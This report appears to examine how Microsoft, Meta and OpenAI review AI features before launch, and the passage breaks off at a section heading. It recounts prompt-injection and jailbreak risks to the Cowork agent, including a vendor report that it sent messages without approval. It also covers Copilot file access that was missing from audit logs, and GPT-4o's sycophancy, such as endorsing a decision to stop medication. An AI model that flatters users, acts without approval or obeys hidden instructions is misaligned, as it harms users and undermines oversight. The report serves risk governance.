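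The government has since published a register of its AI systems, compiled partly from these assessments, so a wrong answer on a form can also end up in the register. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of that register, cites research showing that outsiders often cannot judge a system from its outputs alone, because its behaviour also depends on undocumented office routines and data handling. For the Employment Insurance model, the missing details would include how many closed claims staff rechecked and how many of those they reopened.

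## How Microsoft sorts features and assigns guardrails

Microsoft releases too many AI features to examine each one with a questionnaire as long as Canada's, which has 106 questions. Its product teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for review before release between July 2025 and June 2026, or about 48 a week. In 2024 they submitted a little over half as many.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, published on 1 September 2026, describes how the company sorts its AI features. An employee answers a few factual questions about a feature, and an automatic system uses the answers to assign the team a matching set of requirements. Quality control then checks that the assessment suits the feature. If the feature could seriously affect someone's life, safety or rights, specialists also conduct a Sensitive Uses review. This is Microsoft's own description, so it shows how the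 company intends the process to work.

### From a few questions to a set of requirements

Microsoft's report does not reproduce the questions. For the email assistant, they might cover whether it can send messages, whether it reads text written by strangers and whether children can use it. A product manager can answer these without training in risk. They also leave less room for optimism than a request to rate the severity of harm. When a Canadian department was asked for such a rating, it claimed "little to no impact" on people owed unemployment benefits.

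A short form can miss risks. If the form has no question about whether the assistant reads incoming mail, nobody may think about instructions hidden in that mail. Answers also go out of date. If a team adds a send button to an assistant that only drafted replies, it should fill in the form again because its most important answer has changed. Microsoft took a similar approach with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and its other office software. According to the company's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the product teams went over their handling of risk with experts before each release cycle.

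The requirements come from the company's Responsible AI Standard, which it rebuilt over the past year. As Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) explains, core requirements always apply, while scenario requirements depend on what a feature can do or where people will use it. One core requirement is to "know" the technology, which means working out which of its capabilities and uses call for more assessment. Scenario requirements cover cases such as these:

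- **Agentic AI**, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps using other software. Teams look for ways an agent could misuse its tools, gain extra permissions, store false information in its memory or interfere with other agents.
- **Sensitive interactions**, such as open-ended conversations with a chatbot that remembers the user. Teams must limit human-like behaviour and help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people.
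- **Frontier models**, the most capable ones. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), early signs of a dangerous capability trigger a deeper assessment.

Unlike Canada's points total, this design doesn't let good results in one area offset a risk in another. If the email assistant reads strangers' messages, its team has to deal with hidden instructions in them, however well the assistant does on everything else. Microsoft can also add a scenario without changing the rest of the Standard, whereas old and new scores became hard to compare after Canada lengthened its questionnaire.

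But Microsoft's report gives no failure rate that would stop a launch. The frontier rules come closest to a blocking criterion. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) commits the company to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

The risk level also affects who does the testing. If Microsoft has not designated a product as high risk, the team that built it generally does the manual red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. High-risk products go to the AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams. It ran more than 100 operations in 2025, compared with 2,500 reviews a year, so most teams probably tested their own work. A feature rated too low can therefore miss the independent test that might have exposed the mistake. Canada has the same problem when departments wrongly score systems at Level I.

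### What triggers a Sensitive Uses review

Microsoft requires a Sensitive Uses review when a foreseeable use or misuse of a system could have any of these effects:

| Trigger | Microsoft's example |
|---|---|
| A consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities | A system that prioritises access to healthcare |
| Significant physical or psychological injury | A safety alert system in an industrial workplace |
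| Restricting or undermining someone's human rights | Cameras with image recognition in public spaces, which could restrict the right to assembly |

Including misuse makes the triggers much broader. A camera system that a city buys to count pedestrians would qualify if police could foreseeably use it to identify protesters.

The Sensitive Uses program handled more than 450 cases from July 2025 to June 2026, nearly a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has processed since 2019. Over 30% involved agents or similar autonomous features. Nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences. One summary page in the report gives the 30% figure for agents as a share of the 2,500 generative AI reviews instead. Both shares could be right, but two other passages give the figure as a share of Sensitive Uses cases.

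The program covers every type of AI, so 18% (450 divided by 2,500) is not the share of generative features that get the stricter review. Microsoft's report from the year before gave generative AI's share of the program's consultations in 2024 as 77%. The reviewers include engineers, lawyers, social scientists and security specialists, and they often set requirements that go beyond the baseline in the Standard.

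The triggers don't fully explain which features get reviewed. Microsoft sent Copilot Cowork to the program "because of Cowork's agentic capabilities", but none of the three triggers mentions agents. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* also lists a feature that lets Microsoft 365 Copilot remember details about its users, which doesn't obviously fit any trigger. The reviewers may read the triggers broadly, since an agent that sends the wrong email could lead to someone losing their job. Reviewing these products was sensible, but a company copying the three triggers would do better to add a fourth for features that act on a user's behalf.

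### Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork is a real product much like the email assistant. A user describes a task, and Cowork carries out the steps in the user's Microsoft 365 account, for example by sending emails, scheduling meetings and editing files. The main risks Microsoft identified were hidden instructions, attempts to talk Cowork out of its rules (jailbreaks), harmful content and unreliable work.

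The guardrails follow from those risks. Cowork asks for approval before it sends or changes content, unless the user's original instructions gave permission. It inherits the user's permissions, so it cannot open payroll files for an intern who lacks access to them. It treats outside text with caution and flags suspected hidden instructions. It also refuses to evaluate the performance of individual employees.

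Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork calls approval the product's "primary safety mechanism". Testers tried to make Cowork email the wrong people, act without approval and exceed its permissions. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" to the main risks but gives no failure rates or baseline, so readers can't estimate the residual risk.

Users can also weaken the approval step. When Cowork asks for permission, the user can choose "Don't ask again" to skip the question for similar actions in that conversation. Microsoft's *Use Cowork*, a guide to the preview version, also describes an "Approve All" button for when several requests are waiting.

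In the earlier example, checks that caught 80% of errors cut misaddressed emails from one in 2,000 to one in 10,000. If users instead check only the first of ten emails, choose "Don't ask again" and send the other nine unchecked, the overall rate is about one in 2,200, barely better than with no approval step. Limiting the choice to one conversation at least keeps an impatient user from switching off the guardrail permanently.

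Removing an ability can work better than asking for approval. Cowork cannot delete files in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage services. The application card lists this as a limitation, but it is also a very good guardrail because users can't click past it.

During the preview, the security vendor PromptArmor reported in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Cowork sent some messages without approval, which could leak private data. A preview should reveal such problems while fewer people are exposed. But Microsoft does not mention the finding in its case study or say whether it fixed the problem before general release.

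Inherited permissions have a weakness too. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* warns that Cowork inherits access to files that people have shared too widely. An employee might never come across a salary spreadsheet mistakenly shared with the whole company, but an agent searching for "budget" could find it in seconds. This guardrail depends on how carefully a company manages its files, so the company should check its sharing settings before switching Cowork on.

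Cowork entered Frontier, Microsoft's early-access program, in late March 2026 and became generally available in June. Microsoft's *Understand Cowork guardrails and limitations* says the program is meant to let customer feedback shape the final product. The version for personal accounts was still in preview in August, and Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* told those users that they were responsible for what it did on their behalf. A longer preview makes sense for home users, who have no IT department to check sharing settings or investigate a strange email. Microsoft does not state what Cowork had to achieve to leave the preview.

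### Copilot Health

Copilot Health is a separate space in Microsoft's consumer chatbot where people can ask health questions and add their medical records and data from wearable devices. Microsoft reports that people already ask its consumer products more than 50 million health questions a day, so holding the feature back would not have stopped people from seeking medical advice from a chatbot. A fair decision requires comparing Copilot Health with the answers people would otherwise get.

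The Sensitive Uses review focused on two ways an answer could go wrong. It could rely on a poor source, or it could be accurate in general but wrong for the person asking. In Microsoft's example, someone asks about calf pain but doesn't mention a recent long-haul flight. The flight matters because sitting for long periods raises the risk of a blood clot.

The team used criteria from the US National Academy of Medicine to favour credible sources over poor ones. For more than 500 common conditions and treatments, Copilot Health also shows information written by Harvard Health, Harvard Medical School's publisher. If the user agrees, it asks follow-up questions to fill in missing details.

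More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, evaluated the product's clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. Clinical and safety experts also helped design large-scale automated tests. This is a serious effort, but Microsoft doesn't report what the evaluators found. The launch would be much harder to justify if clinicians judged 2% of answers unsafe than if they judged 0.02% unsafe. Reliable sources also don't guarantee good answers, because a model can misread a page or apply it to the wrong patient.

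In May 2026, Microsoft released Copilot Health to selected users in the United States aged 18 and over. The company chose this group to match the people in its user research, a good rule for a first release. A team that has studied only adults has little basis for offering health advice to a 14-year-old, who may describe symptoms differently and be hiding them from a parent.

Smart Impression, another Microsoft health product, can use a stronger guardrail because its users are doctors. It drafts the summary section of a radiology report, and the draft cannot enter a patient's record until a radiologist signs off on it. Microsoft reported in 2025 that more than 100 radiologists produced 40,000 reports with it during a private preview. By the end of the later public preview, radiologists were accepting half the drafts unchanged. Those drafts may have been excellent, or busy doctors may have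 started to skim. Microsoft could check by inserting known errors into some test drafts and counting how many the radiologists catch. People using Copilot Health have no expert to check its answers, so it has to rely more on its sources and follow-up questions as guardrails.

### MAI-Image-1

MAI-Image-1, released in autumn 2025, generates images from written descriptions. Microsoft says its developers first assessed the model's inherent risk by testing it without external guardrails, and found that hostile prompts could produce a limited range of harmful images. They then turned on filters that screen the user's request and the finished image, and tested again. Some doubtful images still got through, so they added more detectors and ran another test with a public benchmark.

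In a final review of child safety, the team found that the model sometimes put children in pictures when nobody had asked for them. A request for "people jumping on a trampoline", for example, might produce children. This is usually harmless, but it raises the chance that a child will appear in a worrying scene. The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless images.

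Microsoft gives no figures for this trade-off, but an invented example shows what it can involve. Suppose that 100 of every million requests would produce a harmful image:

| Filter setting | Harmful images blocked | Harmless images blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 90 of 100 | 5,000 |
| Stricter | 98 of 100 | 20,000 |

The stricter setting stops eight more harmful images but blocks 15,000 more harmless ones, or 1,875 for each harmful image stopped. That ratio is reasonable for a filter that protects children from exploitation but far too high for one that prevents ugly typography. Each type of harm therefore needs its own threshold, and a team should record how many harmless requests each filter blocks.

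The successor model, MAI-Image-2, launched in spring 2026 with the same basic safeguards. Reviewers checked more than 2,000 of its images by hand and found very few that might be harmful, such as one of a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Microsoft judged the risk to be low. However, a sample of 2,000 can rule out only common problems. Even if reviewers had found no harmful images, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 images per million. The automated tests and continued monitoring therefore matter more than the manual check.

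Microsoft added further safeguards according to where people would use the model. It tightened the filtering of images involving children before offering MAI-Image-2 to outside developers. It also uses automated judges to check finished images in Bing Image Creator, its consumer product. This supports NAVER's argument for assessing the service as well as the model.

### Guardrails by tier

Microsoft does not publish its risk levels, so the table below sorts the guardrails from these products into three suggested tiers. The low tier covers features that only make suggestions on everyday topics, such as a tool that proposes subject lines. The medium tier covers features whose output could itself cause harm, such as an image generator. The high tier covers features that act for the user or meet a Sensitive Uses trigger.

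| Guardrail | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Standard filters | Stricter thresholds for the worst harms | Stricter thresholds, plus defences against hidden instructions |
| Permissions | Only the data the task needs | Only the data the task needs | No more access than the user has, and no ability to take the most damaging actions |
| Human approval | The user can edit or ignore the suggestion | The user chooses whether to use the output | The user approves each message or change, and a professional signs off specialist work |
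| Age and access limits | The product's usual rules | Extra protection for children | Adults or approved customers only, until tests cover other groups |
| Staged rollout | Optional | Preview before general release | Small selected group, with a written exit condition |
| Monitoring | User reports and error rates | Regular review of flagged requests and outputs | A log of every action, and someone with authority to stop the feature |

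The high tier draws mainly on Cowork, Copilot Health and Smart Impression, and the medium tier on the image models. The low tier and the written exit condition are additions. A team should leave out any guardrail that doesn't address a real risk. For example, Copilot Health needs good sources more than an approval button, because reading an answer doesn't send anything to anyone.

A feature with several guardrails can still have a high residual risk. Suppose attackers send 1,000 emails containing hidden instructions and a filter stops 900. If users spot 80% of the bad actions caused by the other 100 at the approval step, 20 attacks succeed. But the emails that get past the filter may also produce the most convincing requests for approval. If users spot only 10% of those, 90 attacks succeed. The team therefore has to test the guardrails together, because multiplying their separate failure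 rates can make the feature look much safer than it is.

Monitoring can also fail. Microsoft acknowledges that external researchers found attackers could use Copilot to open files without the access appearing in the main audit log. A separate logging system had captured the activity, so the company could search more than 90 million records. It found no evidence of harm to customers and repaired the log. Without the second system, it would have had no reliable way to check for harm. A high-tier feature should therefore have a test confirming that its actions appear in the log before anyone relies on the log to catch problems.

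### A refusal, and the missing figures

Sometimes no guardrail is good enough. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports the company's claim that it has declined to build and deploy certain AI applications, including live facial recognition requested by California police. The human rights trigger should catch this kind of use. A false match could lead an officer to stop or arrest an innocent person, and asking the officer to confirm the match would offer little protection if the officer had only seconds to decide.

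Microsoft supplies facial recognition only to customers it approves, and government agencies must meet strict criteria, as the company explained in 2025. The same technology can therefore be allowed for one use and prohibited for another. Microsoft also keeps a list of restricted uses, and its rules prohibit deploying other companies' AI applications that fall into a restricted category.

One refusal shows that reviewers can say no, but Microsoft does not report how many of the 2,500 features or 450 Sensitive Uses cases it delayed or refused. It has held products back, including Windows Recall in 2024, but the report's case studies all describe products it later released. If reviewers approved all 450 sensitive cases without changes, the program would be little more than paperwork, whereas 100 refusals might mean that teams were proposing many bad ideas or that reviewers were blocking good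 ones. Even a count of features released, released with extra conditions, delayed and refused would help readers judge which is closer to the truth.

The report also leaves out how long reviews took. Microsoft claims to have made them more rigorous and more efficient, but outsiders cannot check the efficiency claim without those times. A median alone would not be enough. If most reviews took two days and one in twenty took four months, the median would not show the long reviews, which are the most likely to involve an unnecessary hold.

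Outside checks do little to fill these gaps. Microsoft worked with ten firms that specialise in AI risk and testing, but the report does not include their findings. Several products, including Copilot Health, are certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but an auditor can confirm that a company follows a sound process without judging whether a particular chatbot gives safe medical advice.

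The report mentions new quality control but omits the most useful figure, which is how often the automatic routing gets the risk level wrong. An error rate of 2% would put about 50 of the 2,500 features on the wrong path. Microsoft could estimate the rate by picking 200 features at random from the lowest level and asking specialists to reclassify them without seeing the original result. If they disagreed on four, the error rate at that level would be about 2%, with a plausible range of roughly 0.5% to 5%. This would take far less work than reviewing every feature twice, and it would show whether a few quick questions are enough to decide which features need a closer look.

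## Meta's automated approval of low-risk launches

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has taken automation further than Microsoft, which uses automatic routing to decide what work a feature needs. At Meta, an automated answer to a questionnaire can be the last outside check before launch. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* described the change in May 2025, drawing on internal company documents.

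Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. These cover whether a new feature could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. Human reviewers had done almost all of this work, and a team could not send an update to billions of users until they approved it. The new process has three steps:

1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases, the team gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them.
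3. The team confirms that it has met the requirements, then launches.

Human review would no longer be the default. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team would decide whether to ask for a review. Meta kept its headquarters in Ireland in charge of decisions about products and data in the European Union, so EU users might see less of the change.

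There is a good case for automating part of this work, because a team that moves a button should not have to wait behind a team launching a chatbot for teenagers. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that automated systems could reduce duplicated effort but that people needed to keep a check on them.

### Who decides that a launch is low-risk

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritize privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive, who asked NPR for anonymity, expected more harm because more products would launch with less scrutiny.

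Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. It sent a similar statement to Fortune. According to *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI to review privacy* (Burleigh, 2025), Meta neither confirmed nor denied the details in NPR's report.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed the report more directly in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, saying, "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said the system applies rules people wrote in advance, such as rules for deleting data. A person takes over if the system flags a problem or the rules don't cover an issue.

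The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argues that a model trained on Meta's past approvals would repeat them, including the bad ones (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025, *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*). Written rules partly answer this objection, because a fixed rule about deleting data would not have that problem. But the system still relies on the team's own answers to work out which rules apply to a feature.

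Meta's promise to automate only low-risk decisions has the same weakness, because someone must first decide which launches are low-risk. A team that describes a companion chatbot for teenagers as "a new chat feature" could get instant approval for something dangerous. Canadian departments that score their own systems could understate risk in a similar way. Meta could make this harder by checking a team's answer about whether users under 18 can open a feature against the feature's actual settings.

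### What Meta has disclosed since

In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), citing the New York Times, reported that more than 100 employees were cut, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. ("Integrity" is Meta's term for problems such as violent content and falsehoods.) Michel Protti, who runs product compliance and privacy, told staff that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". Shibu's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (2025) reported that Protti explained the cuts by saying technology could now handle routine processes.

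In March 2026, Meta published a fuller account, Protti's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, which reports that the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. AI fills in documents, finds the requirements that apply and scans proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code. A team can fix a privacy flaw more easily then than on the day before launch. In most cases, AI does "a first pass" and experts double-check it for accuracy.

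These accounts differ from NPR's on several points:

| Question | NPR's account | Meta's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | An AI-driven system, in up to 90% of cases | People, who write the rules and oversee the system |
| What sends a launch to a human reviewer? | Usually the product team's own choice | A problem flagged by the system, or an issue the rules don't cover |
| Which subjects does automation cover? | Possibly AI safety, youth risk and integrity | Low-risk decisions, in areas including AI governance and youth protection |

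The two descriptions of the subjects covered could both be right, because a larger font in teenagers' accounts is a low-risk decision about young people. The disagreement over human review matters more. Teams are not really getting an instant decision if experts check every result before launch, but if experts check only a sample, most launches go ahead without anyone outside the team looking at them.

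Meta has not published the figures that would settle this, including how many automated decisions people check, whether they do so before launch and, most importantly, how often the system approves something it should have sent to a person. A claim of greater accuracy means little without error rates for both the old process and the new one. There is also reason not to rely on the company's word, because a New Mexico jury found in September 2026 that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about subjects including data privacy and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*.

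### What an audit can catch

An invented example shows why the error rate matters. Suppose a company conducts 20,000 reviews a year, and 2% of the launches are truly high-risk. Its automated screen sends 90% of the high-risk launches to human reviewers and approves the rest by mistake:

| | High-risk | Lower-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 360 | 1,640 | 2,000 |
| Automatic approval | 40 | 17,960 | 18,000 |
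| **Total** | **400** | **19,600** | **20,000** |

The company could truthfully report that 99.8% of its automatic approvals were correct, or that the screen missed one in ten high-risk launches. The second figure is much more useful, because high-risk launches are so rare that a screen that approved all 20,000 launches without reviewing them would still be right 98% of the time.

Suppose auditors re-examine a random 5% of the automatic approvals, or 900 launches. If they recognise every mistake they see, they would catch about two of the 40 on average, with a 13% chance of catching none. Even if they found two, the true number of mistakes could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 145, so the company would learn little about the size of its problem.

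The auditors would do better to concentrate on launches where a mistake is likely. Warning signs might include a feature that minors can use, an ability to send messages or money, or a team that changed its answers after the first set triggered a human review. Suppose these signs pick out 1,800 of the automatic approvals, and that group contains 24 of the 40 mistakes. The same 900 checks could then catch far more:

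| Audit | Checks with warning signs | Checks without | Mistakes caught on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90 | 810 | 2.0 |
| Mostly targeted | 700 | 200 | 9.5 |
| Fully targeted | 900 | 0 | 12.0 |

The fully targeted audit catches the most mistakes, but it can't find any among launches without warning signs, so the mostly targeted audit is a better choice. Its 200 checks of those launches are too few to measure a rare error, but they would almost certainly find at least one mistake if the screen were wrongly approving 5% of them.

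The company could also test the screen on old cases. If it resubmitted 300 launches that people had already judged high-risk, and the screen sent 270 of them to a reviewer, the true detection rate would plausibly be between 86% and 93%. This is an easy way to get the missing figure, but it may overstate the screen's detection rate, because teams may have written their old answers more carefully when they expected a person to read them.

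An audit also has to happen early, because a rollback can't undo conversations children have already had with a dangerous chatbot. Launches with warning signs should therefore wait for their audit or start with a very small group of adults.

### Human review can fail too

People miss things too, so the 40 missed launches don't show that the company should return to human review. If its reviewers overlook 5% of the 360 high-risk launches they receive, another 18 get through, for a total of 58. The old process would have let more through only if reviewers had missed over 14.5% of all 400, which is possible, since they would have had ten times as many launches to read. Automation also lets 17,960 lower-risk launches go ahead without waiting for a reviewer. But if the company then dismisses many of its reviewers, as Meta did, those who remain may be as rushed as before.

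Meta's chatbot guidelines are an example of people approving something they should have stopped. In August 2025, the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages that defined which behaviour staff and contractors should accept when building and training Meta's generative AI products. The guidelines allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved the guidelines.

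Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages about romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently.

The staff had approved a set of rules, not a particular launch, so the case can't show how often Meta's launch reviewers made mistakes. But automation would not have solved the problem it exposes, because a screen that applied these guidelines would have passed a chatbot that followed them. An auditor who only compared the decision with the guidelines would have agreed. Auditors need to question the rules as well, and a ban on romantic or sexual conversations with minors should be a blocking criterion.

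Even good reviewers can't prevent harm if executives can ignore them. Internal documents filed in a New Mexico lawsuit indicated that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved minors' access to chatbot companions that safety staff had warned could engage in sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quoted an employee who wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls but that leaders of the generative AI group had resisted. The documents also indicated that Zuckerberg opposed explicit conversations with minors.

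Stone said the state's portrayal was inaccurate and relied on selective information, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*. If the filing is right, though, the reviewers did their job, and hiring more of them would not have helped. They needed the power to stop the launch, or at least a rule requiring anyone who overruled them to record the reason.

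### Checks from outside the company

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, does not allow Meta to abolish its privacy reviews. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires one before Meta introduces any new or modified product, service or practice. Meta must record the result, such as approval, approval subject to safeguards or rejection. These are close to the three outcomes of a launch scorecard.

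Meta must also write a fuller statement for any product that poses a material privacy risk, such as a product for minors or one that uses health data. The statement must list any known safeguards that Meta chose not to use and explain why. Other companies should copy this requirement, because it makes a team justify leaving out guardrails as well as describe the ones it built.

The order does not specify that a person must conduct the review, so an automated one might comply. But it requires an independent assessor to examine the whole privacy program every two years for 20 years. The assessor must identify the evidence behind each finding, such as sampling and testing, and cannot rely mainly on assertions by Meta's managers. Meta selects the assessor, but the FTC can reject its choice, and Meta can remove an assessor only with the approval of a committee of independent directors. According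 to an FTC fact sheet, Zuckerberg must also personally certify compliance, with possible civil and criminal penalties.

In 2023, the FTC cited an assessor's finding of "gaps and weaknesses" in Meta's privacy program, as Appel (2023) reported for Compliance Week. The FTC then proposed a much stricter rule, which would have barred Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the program had no material gaps.

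A commentary, *FTC attempts end run to ban Meta from monetizing minors data* (2023), objected that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches". The objection is fair, because a gap in how Facebook handled photographs could have held up a harmless change to WhatsApp. Holding only the products that a gap affects would be more sensible. The proposal has not taken effect. Meta has gone to court to stop the FTC from reopening the 2020 case, and MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) reports that the US government asked the court in April 2026 to reject Meta's latest attempt. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reported that the dispute was still in court in November, when Meta's lawyer argued that a federal judge, not the FTC, had authority over the settlement.

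The FTC order also covers only personal information, so a privacy review might find nothing wrong with a chatbot that flirts with a child, as long as it doesn't misuse any data.

In December 2026, Meta agreed to another outside check. Meta and five other companies (Google, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX) told the White House they would each, by 31 December, form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and the companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

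The controls in the agreement are meant to keep models from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could examine them thoroughly without seeing the questionnaire for a new Instagram feature or the guidelines for Meta's chatbot. For the audit to cover launches as well, Meta would have to let the auditor choose a sample of automatic approvals and publish how many a person should have reviewed.

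## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

Human reviewers can prevent a mistaken release only if their doubts can change the decision. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version did well in automated tests and trial users liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished.

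The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of honest or useful answers. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reported that when a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites users' reports that ChatGPT endorsed a decision to stop taking medication.

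### Five days in April

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence of events:

| Day | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completes the rollout |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | OpenAI monitors early use and decides by Sunday that the model is misbehaving. Late that night it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation |
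| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins a full rollback |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback finishes after about 24 hours |

OpenAI changed the system prompt quickly, but such changes affect a model's answers less than further training does, as the company later acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The full rollback took longer because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so each day mattered. Noticing the problem sooner would have reduced exposure far more than rolling back faster. If traffic moved evenly to the new version over the first day and back over the last, total exposure equaled about four days of full use, ignoring the new system prompt. The rollback accounted for half a day of that. An instant rollback on Monday would therefore have reduced exposure by only an eighth, while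 starting the same slow rollback on Saturday would have halved it.

A rollback can also fail because the earlier version has the same fault. OpenAI returned users to its late March version, known internally as GG, and called it more balanced. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. The company did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding by going back further. A team should test the restored version for the same fault before it treats an incident as over.

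### The review as a scorecard

OpenAI checked updates in several ways before releasing them. One was an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their responses with those of users who have the old one.

| Check | What it covered | Power over the release | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, using fixed sets of prompts | Helped narrow the list of candidates | Generally good, including on behaviour |
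| Expert spot checks | How the model came across to experienced designers who talked with it | None in practice | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Could block | No failure reported |
| Hallucination and deception tests | False or misleading answers | Mostly tracked progress | Not reported |
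| Small A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | No stated rule, but decisive here | Users liked it |

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of its testers' subjective doubts. It launched the update, and later called that the wrong decision.

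Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the New York Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A member of that team said the new version had felt off. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. The difference matters because a report that the model seems "slightly off" is much easier to dismiss than one that names a fault the company can test for.

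Georgetown Law asked who had authorised the release and what performance it required. OpenAI's two public explanations answer neither question.

### No test for flattery

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it. Some of OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not part of release decisions. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one in time.

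The tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users seeking dangerous help. They were poorly suited to cases where someone asks for advice in good faith and is harmed by the answer. Zeloni and colleagues designed a gate in which missing evidence can never produce a pass, but that rule wouldn't have helped because it applies only to questions on the scorecard, and sycophancy wasn't on OpenAI's. A company can find such gaps by going through its own behaviour rules and naming the test that covers each one.

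Georgetown Law also points to departures from OpenAI's safety teams and to a Financial Times report that the company had cut the time and resources for safety testing. Those changes may have weakened its reviews, but they don't explain this gap, because OpenAI had no sycophancy test to cut.

### Counting the same approval twice

During the final stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its other changes included updates to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy.

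Training had taught the model to win users' approval, and the A/B test measured that same approval. A larger test would not have solved this problem. If 55% of users prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, the flattering version would win about 82% of tests with 100 comparisons and almost every test with 10,000. More cases helped with counting an email assistant's mistakes, but here they would only make the wrong choice look more certain.

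OpenAI needed a measure that the training had not rewarded. For example, experts could have rated answers to bad business plans without knowing which version wrote each answer. OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help when people can later tell that they got bad advice. It would help less when someone is still happy with a chatbot that has encouraged a delusion.

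### A warning that could not block

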